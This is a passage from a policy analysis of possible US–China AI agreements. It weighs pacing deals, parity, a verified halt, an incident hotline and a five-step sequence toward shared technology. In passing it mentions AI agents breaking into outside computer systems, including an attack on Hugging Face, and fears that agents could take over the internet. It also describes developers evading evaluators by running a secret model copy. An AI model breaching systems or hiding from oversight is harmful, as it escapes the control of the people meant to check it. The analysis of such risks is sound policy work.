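Chinese officials and researchers objected to this combination of pacing and controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington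 restricted China's access to frontier computing power.

In a post widely read as Beijing's conditions for talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the two governments distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also demanded that the United States prove that any rules bind its own companies.

Amodei's plan partly meets the demand about American companies, since those companies would admit evaluators before China had to do anything. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the demand, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits. That assessment is generous, because the audits do not begin until 2028, and in September the federal government was still keeping its framework for frontier models secret.

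Lee's question has a good answer for the narrow agreements. China doesn't need more American chips to test whether its models help people make pathogens. An equal speed limit on AI development is harder to defend because it would keep China the same distance behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

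China could make threats of its own. Besides rare earths, it supplies many of the data centre components that the American AI boom relies on, as Kyle Chan notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Hostile language could also reduce public support for an agreement in democracies. Lorenzo Falcucci's letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperating against common threats. He prefers to start with what each country could lose.

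The Trump administration has not accepted the package either. On 8 September Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei concentrates on American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and so encouraging other companies to race.

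Competition between American companies could make the package fail before China had to decide anything. If one company refused to slow down and Congress had not passed a law requiring it to, the others would have little reason to keep holding back. If American companies did slow down but China overtook them, Washington would come under pressure to let them speed up again.

### Parity and shared access

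The United States and China could begin to pursue parity through a joint laboratory like the one Goldstein and Salib proposed. In a LawAI commentary, they argue that if both countries obtained transformative AI at the same time, this would preserve the existing balance of power and reduce the risk of war. Beijing would get equally good AI without having to overtake the United States. Washington would give up its lead, but it would no longer have to fear that China would win the race or attack to prevent an American victory.

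In a milder version without a laboratory, American companies could wait at an agreed level until Chinese companies reached it, and both countries would then advance at the same speed. At present the wait would last about four to seven months. The US government would not have to hand over any chips or models, but it would have to relax its controls enough for China to keep up afterwards.

Many Americans would see this as a gift to an authoritarian rival. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is not to squander their advantage. China could also use better AI to watch its own citizens, and it already exports more surveillance equipment than any other country.

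The best reply is that the American lead is short and may not last. A president who refuses parity today might ask for it in a few years from a weaker position. Parity would also leave the military balance roughly where it is, and the United States has lived with a nuclear-armed China since 1964. This reply doesn't address what parity would mean for Chinese dissidents, and it fails if the American advantage in compute is about to turn a lead of months into one of years, because Washington would then be giving up a much larger lead than it has now.

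Equal rivals would still need a way to punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres sustains US–China cooperation. This threat suits parity better than an allied lead, because at parity each country could carry it out. A secret project would still be the most likely form of cheating.

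An agreement to maintain parity might survive a change in who leads, since neither country's consent would have depended on staying ahead. If China were ahead, it would have to wait for the United States to catch up. Whether Chinese leaders would keep that promise is as uncertain as whether American leaders would.

### A verified halt with side payments

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for a halt, and side payments could make it more attractive to Beijing. China would be giving up its attempt to catch up, so it might ask for lower tariffs, medicines developed with American AI, or chips for running existing models. Chips would be safer to give during a halt than during a race, as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for training. But the chips would let China move faster if the halt collapsed.

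Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause is an objection to the United States stopping alone. In a verified halt, American companies would stop only if inspectors found that Chinese companies had stopped as well. The Center for American Progress notes that his remark assumed China would not cooperate, so evidence of Chinese cooperation might change his mind.

A more basic objection is that a halt would do too much harm, because people would wait longer for cures, investors would lose money and the United States could lose its lead to a rival that continued in secret. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

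Supporters of a halt can reply that companies could still sell today's models and find new uses for them, so the world would keep some of AI's benefits. They can also argue that relying on Amodei's confidence in safe development is itself a gamble. Even very large economic losses are worth accepting if an uncontrollable superintelligence is likely, but not if it is unlikely. No side payment could settle a disagreement about that likelihood, because paying a government gives it no evidence of how dangerous AI is.

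The timing of a halt also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has already gone beyond what safety research can handle remains dangerous while development is paused. If governments halted development too late, they would also have to restrict the use of existing models, and companies would lose some of the income that was meant to make the halt bearable.

If either country cheated, it would probably start with research, the part of the treaty that is hardest to inspect. The treaty could survive a change in who leads if both countries had stopped at the same level. But if one country had secretly found a much better training method, it would gain more than its rival from ending the halt.

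### Competition with a few safeguards

Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* comes closest to what the two governments are already doing. Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, drafted it with the AI model Astra and doubts that politics will allow it. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, would lead a permanent dialogue that meets every three months in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups continuing in between. They would discuss shared dangers, including accidental nuclear escalation, engineered pathogens, AI incidents and financial crises. Neither government would have to abandon its technological ambitions or the policies that protect its lead.

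AI Frontiers cites a Cold War precedent in which American and Soviet companies competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements.

Beijing has a selfish reason to take part. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders are probably more afraid of an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than of their own companies doing so. If so, they gain from learning how Washington supervises its companies. The Center also says Washington considered asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information about cyberattacks, but the Center calls that inadequate after the summer's incidents.

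Both governments can accept this package because neither gives up anything that affects who wins. For the same reason, it does little to slow the race. Both could still accept it if the lead changed, since the hotline would be just as useful to the United States if it fell behind.

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ranked plans by how much political will they would need. Plan A assumes enough support for a strong international agreement to slow down, which could mean a verified halt or a strict pacing deal. In Plan B, Washington makes it a top security priority to give American companies time for safety work, and they get one to three years. An allied lead or pacing with chip controls could provide that time. Plan C relies on the leading company to use up its lead on safety work. In Plan D even that company is unwilling, so a few worried employees do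 what they can.

The companies' partial pauses in 2026 fall somewhere between Plans C and D. The new incident channel shows that both governments are paying attention, but neither has shown the will that Plan A or B would require.

### What allies and third countries can block

Chip-supplying allies can undermine any package that depends on denying China chips. When O'Keefe was writing in 2024, TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. South Korea and Japan also supply important equipment or components. Each government hurts its own companies when it keeps them out of the Chinese market, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argues that Trump has given all four reason to reconsider. Washington can use its export rules to pressure foreign factories, but every threat gives them another reason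 to stop using American technology.

The allies could also obstruct parity, though for different reasons. China would need many more advanced chips to stay level with the United States, and some might have to come from Taiwan. Taiwanese leaders would be reluctant to supply a government that claims their country. Japan might object to any deal that strengthened a nearby military rival.

A verified halt would need more countries to join than the other strategies would, because a developer could move anywhere with enough chips and electricity. But the United States and China could act together against a country that hosted such a developer. Washington and its allies could withhold chips, and Beijing could withhold rare earths and data centre components. An American-led coalition without China would have much less power over a country willing to buy from Huawei.

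Countries with two possible suppliers can more easily reject strict safety rules. Huawei has bid to build data centres for Egypt's government, and according to NDTV, Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But Axios notes that wealthy Middle Eastern countries are also close to China and have little incentive to take sides. If the allies made membership too burdensome, such countries could take a Chinese offer with fewer conditions.

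No third country can stop Trump and Xi from setting up a hotline or promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which is another reason the most limited package has come first.

### From a hotline to shared technology

The two governments could try to build on that hotline in five steps: reporting incidents, testing systems jointly, declaring data centres, limiting the speed of AI development and sharing technology. They have agreed in principle only to the first.

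The two governments would begin by deciding when to use the incident channel. For example, each might promise to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent had broken into outside computer systems. Even if OpenAI had told US officials as soon as it suspected its own agents, Washington's deadline for reporting the Hugging Face attack would have been 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the attack and letting them ask questions, which would be an easy way to start.

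This step could fail the first time an incident is embarrassing or looks deliberate. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese port, Beijing might not believe it was an accident. If Washington stayed silent and Beijing later traced the agent to the United States, the channel would have done more harm than good.

Next, the governments would agree on what counts as a security threat and test for it. They might start with models that help people make biological weapons or that attack computer systems without instructions. American officials can already download and test Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese officials cannot do the same with closed American ones, so evaluators inside American companies could run the agreed tests and report only the results.

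The likely dispute is over open-weight models. If a Chinese model failed a test, Washington might demand that its developer keep it private. Open releases win customers for Chinese companies, so Beijing could reasonably suspect Washington of a commercial motive. The governments would then be arguing over the distinction that CCTV wanted them to settle first.

In the third step, each country would declare its largest data centres and let inspectors visit one or two. The security services in both countries would probably resist for fear of spying and sabotage, and Beijing would want an amnesty for companies that declared smuggled chips. This is the first step that would require both governments to give up something important, so the sequence is more likely to stop here than at the hotline.

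A speed limit on AI development would come next, but there is no agreed way to measure speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pausing". A waiting period would be easier to check. For example, developers might have to let evaluators test each new model for two months before using it to help build the next one.

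If a company normally takes four months to develop each model, a two-month wait would extend the cycle to six months and slow progress by a third. If AI later cut development time to one month, the same wait would extend the cycle to three months and slow progress by two-thirds. A fixed waiting period therefore restrains companies most when AI is speeding up its own development. But the advantage of cheating by skipping the wait would also grow, from moving 50% faster than competitors to moving three times as fast. Evaluators would need to know which model was doing the research, and a company could hide this by running a secret copy.

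Finally, the United States would begin sharing technology as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping within the limit. It could publish safety research from the start, as the Center for American Progress recommends. It might provide models for medical research after three months of compliance and a limited number of chips at inspected sites after six. China would admit more inspectors with each delivery. This step could fail if China refused benefits that Washington could withdraw, if Congress banned the chip sales, or if either country suddenly pulled far ahead.

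The whole sequence could easily fail even if each step is likely to work. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 33%. At 90%, it is 59%. Each step therefore needs to benefit both governments even if the next never happens. Incident reporting easily does this, but declaring data centres does so only if what each government learns is worth the secrets it reveals.

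If the governments started in January 2027 and took six months over each of the first four steps, they would not have a working speed limit until January 2029. That is far too late if Amodei is right that agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Trump also leaves office that month, so Xi would have to accept the limit under Trump and rely on the next president to deliver the technology.
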